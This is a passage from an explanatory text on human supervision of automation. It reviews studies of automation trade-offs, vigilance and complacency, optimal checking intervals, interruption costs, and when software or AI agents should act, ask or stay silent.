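Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and that these four gave little support for the trade-off. Routine performance improved with more automation in Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots, but it got worse in one study of military personnel and was unrelated to the amount of automation in another. The fourth study, of air traffic controllers, was the only one to measure return-to-manual performance, and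 it found no relation between the amount of automation and any measure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the idea on licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. A computerised procedure system helped crews to test the plant's pressure-relief system. The researchers compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

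Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system kept working, so it might well have helped crews deal with the fault. A proper test would have switched the procedure system off or made it suggest a wrong step. This objection seriously weakens any claim about return-to-manual performance, but the result still matters to a designer whose main worry is a fault in the plant.

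They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is convincing too, because an operator could score well from general knowledge of the plant.

The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a benefit in normal running came with worse performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 preview of the experiment listed a result of zero for routine performance, but the published paper says the experiment did not measure it. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled the fault. Wickens and colleagues wanted the researchers to report the study's statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting an effect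 of a given size.

The last objection concerned the operators' own opinions. When asked about problems of being out of the loop, the operators gave answers that fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning put less weight on these answers because performance had not changed. This was defensible, since people can misjudge their own performance, but the operators were experts, and the questions addressed the disputed effect more directly than the other measures did.

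These objections weaken the nuclear study as evidence against the trade-off, but they don't show that the trade-off holds for professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept this and call the question open.

The argument continued in 2024, after Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of automation failures. One critic repeated that their simulator study could not support their conclusion, and objected that they paid too little attention in the taxonomy to the barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident. Another commentator called the taxonomy innovative but said that its categories overlapped and did not set out causes and effects. The second commentator also recommended Bayesian statistics, which can estimate how strongly the data support the absence of an effect, something an ordinary non-significant result can't show.

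This distinction matters in design because different failures leave the supervisor with different work. If the drone's landing software stops, the operator has to land by hand. If the software picks a pad with people on it, the operator has to notice the mistake. If a motor fails while the software is working perfectly, the software may be the best help available. Endsley and Kaber studied the first situation, Sarter and Schroeder studied the second, and the nuclear experiment covered the third, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

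### Railway signallers during a disruption

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. The signallers worked on a training simulator with three systems already in wide use on British railways. In the manual system, the signaller set every train's route. In the middle system, the signaller could set up fixed routes that trains then followed automatically. The most automated system used the timetable to set routes and to decide which train should go first when two conflicted.

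Each signaller used each system for half an hour, in varying order. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains round it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how closely the trains kept to the timetable.

| System | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score for the whole session |
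|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Fixed routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload was lower at higher levels of automation, even during the disruption. This is good evidence that automation can help experts at a busy time, because the automatic system kept routing trains in areas the closure didn't affect. But its advantage over manual working shrank from 2.6 points to 1.8, and its advantage over fixed routes fell by more than half. Balfe and colleagues compare the steep rise in workload to clumsy automation. The comparison only partly fits, since automatic route setting remained the easiest system to use after the closure.

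Some of the new work was controlling the automation. Its rules could not cover every disruption, so signallers placed electronic reminders on the track layout to stop it from sending trains the wrong way. They spent nearly five times as long on reminders with automatic route setting as with fixed routes. An estimate of the attention such a system requires should include the time people spend preventing unhelpful actions.

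Timetable scores did not differ significantly between the middle system and the most automated one, and two of the six signallers scored higher with fixed routes. Setting up the routes at the start briefly raised signallers' workload, which then stayed fairly steady until the closure. Balfe and colleagues suggest that a simpler system of this kind may provide much of the benefit at lower cost.

The experiment involved six people in half-hour sessions, so it can't show how signallers would cope with delays that build up over a shift. The researchers didn't measure situation awareness, because there was no validated way to do so in signalling, and they never switched the automation off. The results therefore apply to a disturbance that the automation can partly handle, and don't show how well a signaller would take over after months of automatic route setting.

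### Choosing a design

None of these experiments identifies a best level of automation. They are more useful if the designer starts with the failures the supervisor will have to handle, then decides how much of each step to automate.

If the supervisor may have to take over by hand, the designer should be most cautious about automating how actions are carried out. Both Endsley and Kaber's experiment and the life-support experiment found problems with automating this step. Approving automatic landings does not replace the regular manual practice that Bainbridge suggested, since students whose aid carried out the plans for them lost some of their skill even though they had approved every plan.

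If the main danger is a wrong recommendation, a lower level of automation may not be enough. Software that only diagnoses a weak battery leaves the operator to choose a landing site, but nearly half of the students with a diagnosis-only aid accepted a false diagnosis. The operator also needs time and a practical way to check the diagnosis. Designers should also be wary of having the person and the software devise options together, because this reduced performance in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. The drone operator might do better planning the route alone or choosing from a complete set of routes.

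The rail study supports more automation where the main danger is a busy period that the software can partly handle. It also suggests first trying an intermediate design, in which the person makes the decisions and the machine carries out the routine ones.

The remaining choice depends on how often failures happen and how much damage they do. Suppose, for illustration, that automatic landing prevents one damaged parcel in every 1,000 flights. The software fails once in 5,000 flights, and operators who rarely land by hand lose one more drone in every 20 failures than operators who do it daily. Over 100,000 flights, automatic landing saves 100 parcels and loses one extra drone. That is probably worthwhile over farmland but not over a crowded street. The designer can't get these figures from rank correlations, and has to estimate them by having trained operators use each version long enough to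 get used to it, then switching the software off.

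## Predicting whether the supervisor will keep watching

An attention budget is accurate only if the supervisor makes every check it lists. If the drone operator's budget includes a five-second scan every minute, the designer has to predict whether the operator will still be making those scans after three hours without a fault. Supervisors miss failures mainly because their attention fades as the watch goes on or moves to other work. A rest break can help a supervisor whose attention has faded, but not one who is busy with another screen.

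### Attention that fades

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more signals as a patrol went on. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their job with a pointer that moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one a second. Participants had to report when the pointer made a double jump, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

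In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev recounts that participants missed many more jumps after the first half-hour and did not recover during a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, puts the initial fall in accuracy at about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline. In many later experiments the fall was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A ten-minute demonstration is therefore a poor test of a watching job, and changing operators every half-hour would be too late to prevent much of the loss.

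Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told some participants to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. Others had to listen for a telephone call as they watched. Waiting for the call made them worse at detecting signals overall, but they improved sharply when the caller urged them to try harder. At least some of the decline in detection could therefore be reversed without a rest.

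A fall in detections can mean that the watcher has become worse at telling a signal from normal activity, or only that the watcher has become less willing to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures the ability to tell signals apart, called sensitivity or d′, as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose the drone operator reports 80 per cent of real faults and 10 per cent of harmless flickers in the first half-hour, then 60 per cent and 3 per cent in the second. The operator now misses twice as many faults, but d′ is 2.1 in both periods.

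According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the vigilance decrement often reflects growing caution about reporting signals, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. The ability to tell signals from non-signals seems to fall only on very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer experiments, some of which also found growing caution, along with momentary lapses of attention. The company can make doubtful readings easier to report if operators have become too cautious, but it needs a better display if the signal is too faint.

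### Overload or underload?

Researchers still disagree about why attention fades. Early theories blamed low arousal. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues instead that watching is demanding, and that people use up their capacity for it faster than they can restore it. Part of the evidence is that people rate watching tasks as hard work and report more distress and less engagement afterwards, with larger changes after harder tasks. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, also changed as people got worse at detecting signals.

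Grier et al. (2003) tested the rival idea that people slip into mindless responding. They compared an ordinary watching task with one that other researchers had designed to encourage mindlessness, in which people pressed a button for every routine event but not for the rare signal. Detection declined in both tasks, and participants rated them as equally demanding and stressful.

Those ratings are weaker evidence against underload than they first appear, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also tiring. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* similarly argues that theories based on mind-wandering can explain why watching feels stressful, while the old arousal theories could not. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* cites direct evidence for underload. Stray thoughts correlated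 with lapses of attention, and the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate, relaxed as performance declined. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people have sometimes done better when researchers made a watching task more varied or gave them a second task.

The overload and underload accounts may describe opposite ends of one scale. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, detection declined when mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate, although this result has not always replicated. A third explanation is that people keep weighing the benefit of the task against other things they could do or think about. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 123 people detected targets while doing a tracking task based on driving. In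 sessions of about 12 minutes, performance declined on some measures but not others, and the pattern also depended on how quickly the targets came. Rann and Almor concluded that overload, underload and this weighing of alternatives all played a part.

Laboratory results may also exaggerate the problem. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement happens largely because people are made to watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that found no decline in sensitivity among mammogram readers, whose mistakes could be fatal. But they also cite realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance that did find declines, so high stakes do not reliably prevent them.

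Overload theory supports giving the drone operator clearer signals and shorter watches, while underload theory supports giving the operator something to do. But extra work can keep an operator awake without keeping their attention on the drone.

### Attention that moves to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when a supervisor has other work. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions, in which they had to keep a moving marker on target by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks and supervise an automatic system that dealt with faults on the engine gauges. If the automation missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. The automation's reliability stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten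 minutes for others.

People detected 33 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected about 97 per cent of failures whether or not reliability varied.

The 97 per cent result rules out several explanations for the misses. People could read the gauges, knew what a failure looked like, and were not worn out by half an hour of watching. They missed failures when they had other tasks to do, probably because those tasks needed constant correction. Neglecting the marker produced a visible error within seconds, while people could usually ignore the gauges without consequence.

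It is less clear why varying reliability helped so much. Periods of frequent failure may have reminded people to look, while a constant rate may have let them settle into a routine. The automation in this experiment failed far more often than automation in working aircraft does. Even the high-reliability version missed about one fault in eight.

In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed just once in a session. Only about half of the people doing several tasks noticed. They were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session, so fading attention probably added to the effect of competing work. In 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who monitored the system without automation.

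An earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency and did not find it. People watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, with or without an aid meant to warn them of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, and people who had it noticed the conflicts about as efficiently as people who did not. This fits the later results, because watching for conflicts was the participants' only job.

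Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 with eye tracking. People were again poor at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Their related work suggests that the problem is worse when people have no explanation for the automation's behaviour. A drone operator who knows that the landing software struggles with wet roofs, for example, can check more often on rainy days.

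Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Habitual approval of a computer's prompts may have similar causes.

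The conditions in the 1993 experiment are common in supervisory jobs. Companies automate a task partly so that its supervisor can do something else, which is why software developers start a second coding agent while the first is running. A test in which the supervisor only watches will therefore overestimate how well supervisors monitor on the job.

### How people divide their looks

In the 1960s John Senders proposed that people look at an instrument about as often as its changes require. He took the rule from communication engineering, where following a signal whose fastest variation is W cycles a minute requires at least 2W looks a minute. For example, if a drone's height rises and falls twice a minute, the operator needs at least four looks a minute to follow it. If its battery reading takes ten minutes to complete a cycle, one look every five minutes is enough. In experiments, people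 did look more often at faster-moving dials, but they tended to look at slow dials more often than necessary and at fast ones not often enough.

Senders's rule predicts that people will monitor automation poorly. A properly working system holds its readings steady, so the supervisor has almost no changes to follow, and a failure may be the first change in months.

Wickens's model combines expected changes with the other influences on where people look:

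attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, and expectancy is how often the person expects new information there. Suppose a designer scores each term from 0 to 3, then adds salience, expectancy and importance and subtracts effort. The drone operator's message queue is bright (2), busy (3), of modest importance (1) and always in view (0), which gives 6. The landing software's status page is plain (0), almost never changes (0), is very important (3) and is one click away (1), which gives 2. The operator will look mostly at the queue, even though the status page matters more. Moving the status into the queue and giving it a colour that stands out would raise its score to 5 without relying on the operator to be more diligent. These scores are illustrative, and a designer would have to fit the weights to people's actual eye movements.

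Competing tasks also change how people scan a screen. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of people doing tracking, monitoring and communication tasks at the same time. When tracking needed more continuous attention, people's eyes moved less randomly between areas of the screen. A supervisor in that position may be less likely to notice a problem by chance.

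### When rare checking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". A supervisor with several displays cannot look at all of them at once and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly, so a missed failure does not prove the supervisor was careless. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes their view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

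To decide whether someone checks too rarely, an investigator needs to know how often they ought to check. In a simple case, each look costs c, failures arrive at an average rate of λ a minute, and each minute that a failure goes undetected costs L. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, looking costs c/T a minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts T/2 minutes before the supervisor sees it. The total cost per minute is:

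cost = c/T + λLT/2

Frequent looks make the first part large, and infrequent looks make the second part large. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λL/2 = 0, so the best interval is:

T = √(2c/λL)

In an illustrative case, each check costs the operator's company 10 pence in lost work, a delivery drone gets stuck once every 500 minutes, and each minute of delay costs £1. The best interval between checks is √(0.20/0.002), or 10 minutes. If better software makes the drone get stuck only once every 50,000 minutes, the best interval becomes 100 minutes. A hundredfold fall in failures makes it sensible to check one-tenth as often.

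The company still gains from the better software, because its total cost falls from 2 pence a minute to 0.2 pence. But each failure now lasts 50 minutes on average instead of 5. Anyone who investigates one will find that the operator had not looked for a long time, even though they were following the best possible schedule.

The calculation changes when a failure does all its damage by a deadline. Suppose it costs K unless the operator notices within D minutes. An operator who looks every T minutes, where T is longer than D, catches a fraction D/T of failures. The cost per minute is then:

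c/T + λK(1 − D/T) = λK + (c − λKD)/T

The operator should look every D minutes if c is less than λKD, and never look if c is more, because each look would then cost more than it can be expected to save. No schedule in between is better than both. If a look costs 10 pence (c), the deadline is one minute (D) and the loss is £500 (K), checking every minute is worthwhile only if the software fails more than once in 5,000 minutes. If the software improves enough to fail less often than that, a sensible operator will stop looking altogether.

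Both formulas assume that a look always reveals the failure and that the person knows the costs and the failure rate. But the rate of rare failures is hard to estimate from experience. After 300 landings without a fault, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 100. The costs may also fall on different people. If the company pays by the parcel, every look costs the operator money, while a crash may injure a stranger. The operator may then have good reason to check far less often than public safety requires.

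### Telling complacency from sensible neglect

Counting missed failures can't show whether a supervisor was complacent. The operator who checks every 100 minutes would miss 95 per cent of faults that last five minutes. People can also look at the right information and fail to use it, as 11 of the students who accepted a false diagnosis did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. A proper test has to record how often people look and compare that with a schedule calculated from costs they know.

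Changing those costs would make the test stronger. If losses build up steadily while a failure goes undetected, a sensible supervisor should look twice as often when the loss per minute quadruples. A complacent supervisor might barely respond to that change, or might cut back on looks by much more than the sensible tenfold after a hundredfold improvement in reliability. Once supervisors have learned the failure rate, they have no sensible reason to keep looking less and less often, so a continued decline would also suggest complacency.

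Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this kind of comparison in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the losses from different ways of dividing attention in the flight simulation and applied the model to existing data. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This can happen when failures must be caught by a deadline, because the best interval between checks then stays the same until failures become too rare to be worth checking for.

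People with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy than they could have, which suggests that they were not behaving optimally. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency explained the poor monitoring. Their conclusion depends on how heavily they penalized looks and misses, and the participants may have weighed these differently.

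Poor monitoring could also result from ordinary learning. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effect of varying reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. The simulation did this without including carelessness as a factor, so the experimental results alone are weak grounds for blaming anyone.

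*How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 experiment on automated driving, found that 40 people trusted the automation much less on a high-risk drive (average rating 3.77) than on a low-risk one (5.72). This is a sensible response to risk, but trusting a system less does not necessarily mean watching it more. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, published in 2026, found that drivers looked away from the road for about 20 per cent of the time on each of five drives, although single glances away tended to get longer over the first four. The average share of time spent looking away can therefore stay the same while the longest glance away, which decides whether someone catches a sudden failure, gets longer.

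Eye movements may eventually help identify the cause as well. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, also from 2026, reports that disengaging from a supervisory task and becoming less vigilant affect eye movements differently. If that holds in real control rooms, an employer could tell whether operators need a rest or less competing work.

The same problem arises with AI agents. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm an agent's progress through a multi-step task, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people oversee increasingly autonomous agents over repeated use. The checking formula needs some changes for agents, because an early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow, and a check may require reading several pages of code.

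A designer can already use the calculation to predict whether a supervisor will catch failures. For each failure the supervisor is supposed to catch, the designer estimates the checking interval that is best for the supervisor, given the supervisor's own costs and the failure rate the supervisor has probably experienced. If that interval is longer than the time available to prevent the damage, the designer should expect the supervisor to miss most such failures, even if the supervisor is conscientious and well rested. Putting the status where the supervisor already looks lowers the cost of checking, but telling the supervisor to be vigilant doesn't change any of the numbers in the formula.

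## Deciding when the machine should act, ask or stay silent

A supervisor who can't watch a machine all the time depends on it to alert them when something needs attention. But every message takes the supervisor away from other work. Under mixed initiative, software that detects something the person may want done can do it, ask first or stay silent. It usually has to choose without definite information about what the person wants.

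### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that must make this choice. Automation should offer something clearly better than doing the job by hand. The software should treat the user's goal as uncertain, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, take account of what the user is attending to, and ask when an answer would settle an important doubt. Because it will sometimes guess wrong, people should be able to start it, stop it and correct its work easily. A wrong guess should do little harm, and the software should attempt less when the user's goal is less clear. It should also be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user.

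Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant added to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not identify a day and time, it showed the most likely week. If the user ignored a question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

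LookOut also had to time its offers, since people want to read a message before they deal with it. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on messages before they called up the scheduling service. This time rose with message length and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also learn a particular user's timing. Horvitz did not compare people working with and without LookOut, so the paper does not show how much the method helps.

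### Working out the thresholds

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a customer tells the drone company that she may be out this afternoon. The software can move her delivery to the evening, and p is the probability that the operator wants it to. The utilities in this table are illustrative.

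| Option | If the operator wants the change | If the operator doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p |

Asking never gets the top score because it always takes some of the operator's time, but it avoids both bad outcomes. It is better than silence when:

0.7 + 0.1p > 1 − 0.6p, so 0.7p > 0.3 and p > 0.43

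Acting is better than asking when:

p > 0.7 + 0.1p, so 0.9p > 0.7 and p > 0.78

The software should therefore stay silent below about 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78.

Now suppose the operator is busy and a question costs 0.2 more, which lowers the expected utility of asking to 0.5 + 0.1p. Asking now beats silence only when 0.7p > 0.5, or p > 0.71. It beats acting only when 0.9p < 0.5, or p < 0.56. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never best. The remaining choice is between acting and silence, and acting is better when:

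p > 1 − 0.6p, so 1.6p > 1 and p > 0.625

With p at 0.7, the software would ask an operator who has time but act without asking a busy one. That may be reasonable for a delivery slot, which the operator can change back. If an unwanted action does serious harm, its utility might be −1 instead of 0. The expected utility of acting is then 2p − 1, and asking is again the best option for p between about 0.71 and 0.79, even when the operator is busy. A designer who raises the penalty for questions at busy times should also reconsider the penalty for mistakes, since a busy operator is less likely to notice them.

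Horvitz gave similar examples of how the threshold for acting can change. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the thresholds.

The method works for any number of options, because each one adds another straight line to the graph of expected utility against p. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) generalises the method this way and does not assume that asking falls between silence and action. In the busy case above, for example, asking is not the best option at any value of p.

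Another way to do the same calculation is to put a value on the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent ask only if the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the penalty for asking. In the drone example with p at 0.6, the best option without asking is silence, worth 0.64. A reliable answer would let the software always choose correctly, worth 1, so the answer is worth 0.36. The average penalty for asking is 0.24 (0.2 if the operator wants the change and 0.3 if not), so the net gain is 0.12.

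The machine can also learn by acting, because people correct mistakes that they notice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. Acting first makes sense for changing the delivery slot if the operator will see the change in time to correct it, but not for releasing a parcel over what may be the wrong garden.

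### What an interruption costs

All these calculations need an estimate of how much a question disrupts the person being asked. The best-known field evidence comes from *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), in which Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert had caused any switch to email or instant messaging within the next 15 seconds. Employees switched this quickly after 41 per cent of email alerts and 71 per cent of messaging alerts.

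People then spent far longer away than the message was likely to need. They took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of their suspended programs after an email alert, and eight minutes after a messaging alert. After a quick response, they took another 16 minutes (email) or 11 minutes (messaging) to return to focused work, which the researchers defined as more than 15 seconds in the original task's window. In 27 per cent of cases, people had not returned within two hours to the window they were using before the interruption. They returned sooner when the window was still mostly visible.

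Not all of this time was lost work, because people often used it to read other email or do another job, and some would have changed tasks soon anyway. The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes for the 16-minute average. The study shows that an alert can draw people away from a task for a long time, but it did not measure how much less they accomplished as a result.

Laboratory experiments give much shorter times because they measure something narrower. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments for Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) had 12 people plan routes, edit documents and sort email. A news article interrupted them, and they had to choose a title for it before going back to work. The researchers had previously used pupil size to find the points in each task where mental workload was lowest and highest. They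 measured the resumption lag, the time from closing the article to the first useful action in the original task:

| When the interruption came | Average resumption lag |
|---|---|
| Between steps, at the point of lowest workload | 2.06 seconds |
| At the point of highest workload | 6.69 seconds |
| At a random moment | 5.66 seconds |

The good and bad moments were often only a few seconds apart, so software would not have to wait long for a better one. But participants were told to resume as quickly as possible, and a first mouse click doesn't show that someone has recovered the whole context of a task. If the drone software asks 12 questions an hour, choosing the best moments instead of random ones would save about 43 seconds of resumption lag an hour, and far more time if it also prevented one ten-minute detour.

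Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interrupting people during tasks with interrupting them between tasks. According to *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010), interruptions during a task increased completion time by up to 27 per cent and caused up to twice as many errors and twice as much anxiety. Hodgetts and Jones (2003) found that people interrupted while solving a planning puzzle resumed it faster if they had a short time to prepare before switching. The drone software could provide this time by displaying "question about drone 4" at the edge of the screen for a few seconds before opening anything over the map.

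### Waiting for a breakpoint

In the laboratory, the experimenter watched each participant and sent the interruption by hand. Oasis was an attempt to automate this by monitoring a person's computer use, detecting breakpoints between units of work, and holding back notifications until one arrived. A fine breakpoint might be a programmer's switch from editing code to testing it, a medium one a move to another file in the same project, and a coarse one a switch from programming to a music player. Interruptions are less disruptive at coarser breakpoints, but the wait for one is usually longer. A drone operator can finish the current job before answering a question about tomorrow's route, but has to be interrupted for a question about a failing battery.

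Some breakpoints are better times to interrupt than others. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) collected 360 resumption lags from another 12 people, all interrupted at boundaries between steps. They predicted the lag from features of the task, including how major the boundary was, how much the person had to remember across it and how hard the next step would be. Their model also predicted the cost of interrupting a different set of tasks with reasonable accuracy. A designer could use the same features to choose when to interrupt a control-room procedure without measuring operators' pupils.

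Recent studies of programming assistants also support waiting. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. Developers took up 52 per cent of the offers made just after they had committed their code (saved a finished piece of work to the project). They dismissed 62 per cent of those made mid-task, for example after they had rejected an AI edit. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because people who have just rejected one suggestion have a reason to distrust the next.

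A silent machine can also take up attention, since people who get no alerts may keep checking for themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded people's work for two weeks, including periods without email alerts. Despite the interruptions, people preferred keeping the alerts to checking repeatedly. Silence saves the drone operator attention only if the operator no longer needs to scan.

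### When AI agents should ask

An AI agent that starts from incomplete instructions may do a lot of work before anyone finds out that it guessed wrong. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a late answer does. Its tasks came from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that removes information from complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the researchers supplied the missing information after the agent had used 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions the task normally needed.

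For short tasks using software tools, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | Told at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal 30 per cent of the way through a task gained about a quarter as much as one that learned it at 10 per cent, and by 70 per cent learning it was useless. Missing inputs mattered less at first, perhaps because agents could find some of them by exploring.

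These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. On code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through still succeeded in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for those that never learned it. On a set of office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made little difference. Gulati and colleagues warn in their abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. A late question can still be worth asking if the agent can revise its work.

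When the researchers let agents ask questions, few did so early. In 100 sessions each on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude despite asking more. All three models are now old.

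Newer models still differ greatly in how well they ask questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. On telephone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher (out of 100) than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher.

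Zhang and colleagues assigned each question one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already given the answer. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75 per cent of the judgements that expressed a preference, they found the conversation with the higher total more tiring. Avoidable questions explained nearly all of this, and question length hardly mattered.

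The simplest remedy was a fixed limit on the number of questions:

| Limit per task | Cut in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16 per cent. When questions were limited, having the model check each one against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced it by another 13 per cent, with little loss of performance. The best limit depended on the model and was higher for those that asked good questions. Asking too little can be a bigger problem than asking too much. On the shopping tasks, even models with no limit discovered only 31 per cent of what the customer wanted.

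The users in this study were programs that revealed their preferences only when asked. Real people volunteer some information and give vague answers, so a company should set its limit from its own logs.

### When several agents share one person

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent also delays every other question that is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its model, each agent lacks one piece of information and can search past records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

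They found that an agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner. Suppose an agent buying equipment doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has prices to compare, it can ask at once and compare them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to search old orders first and ask only if that fails. In one of their numerical cases, the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent was given some independent work. Asking fewer questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a good design.

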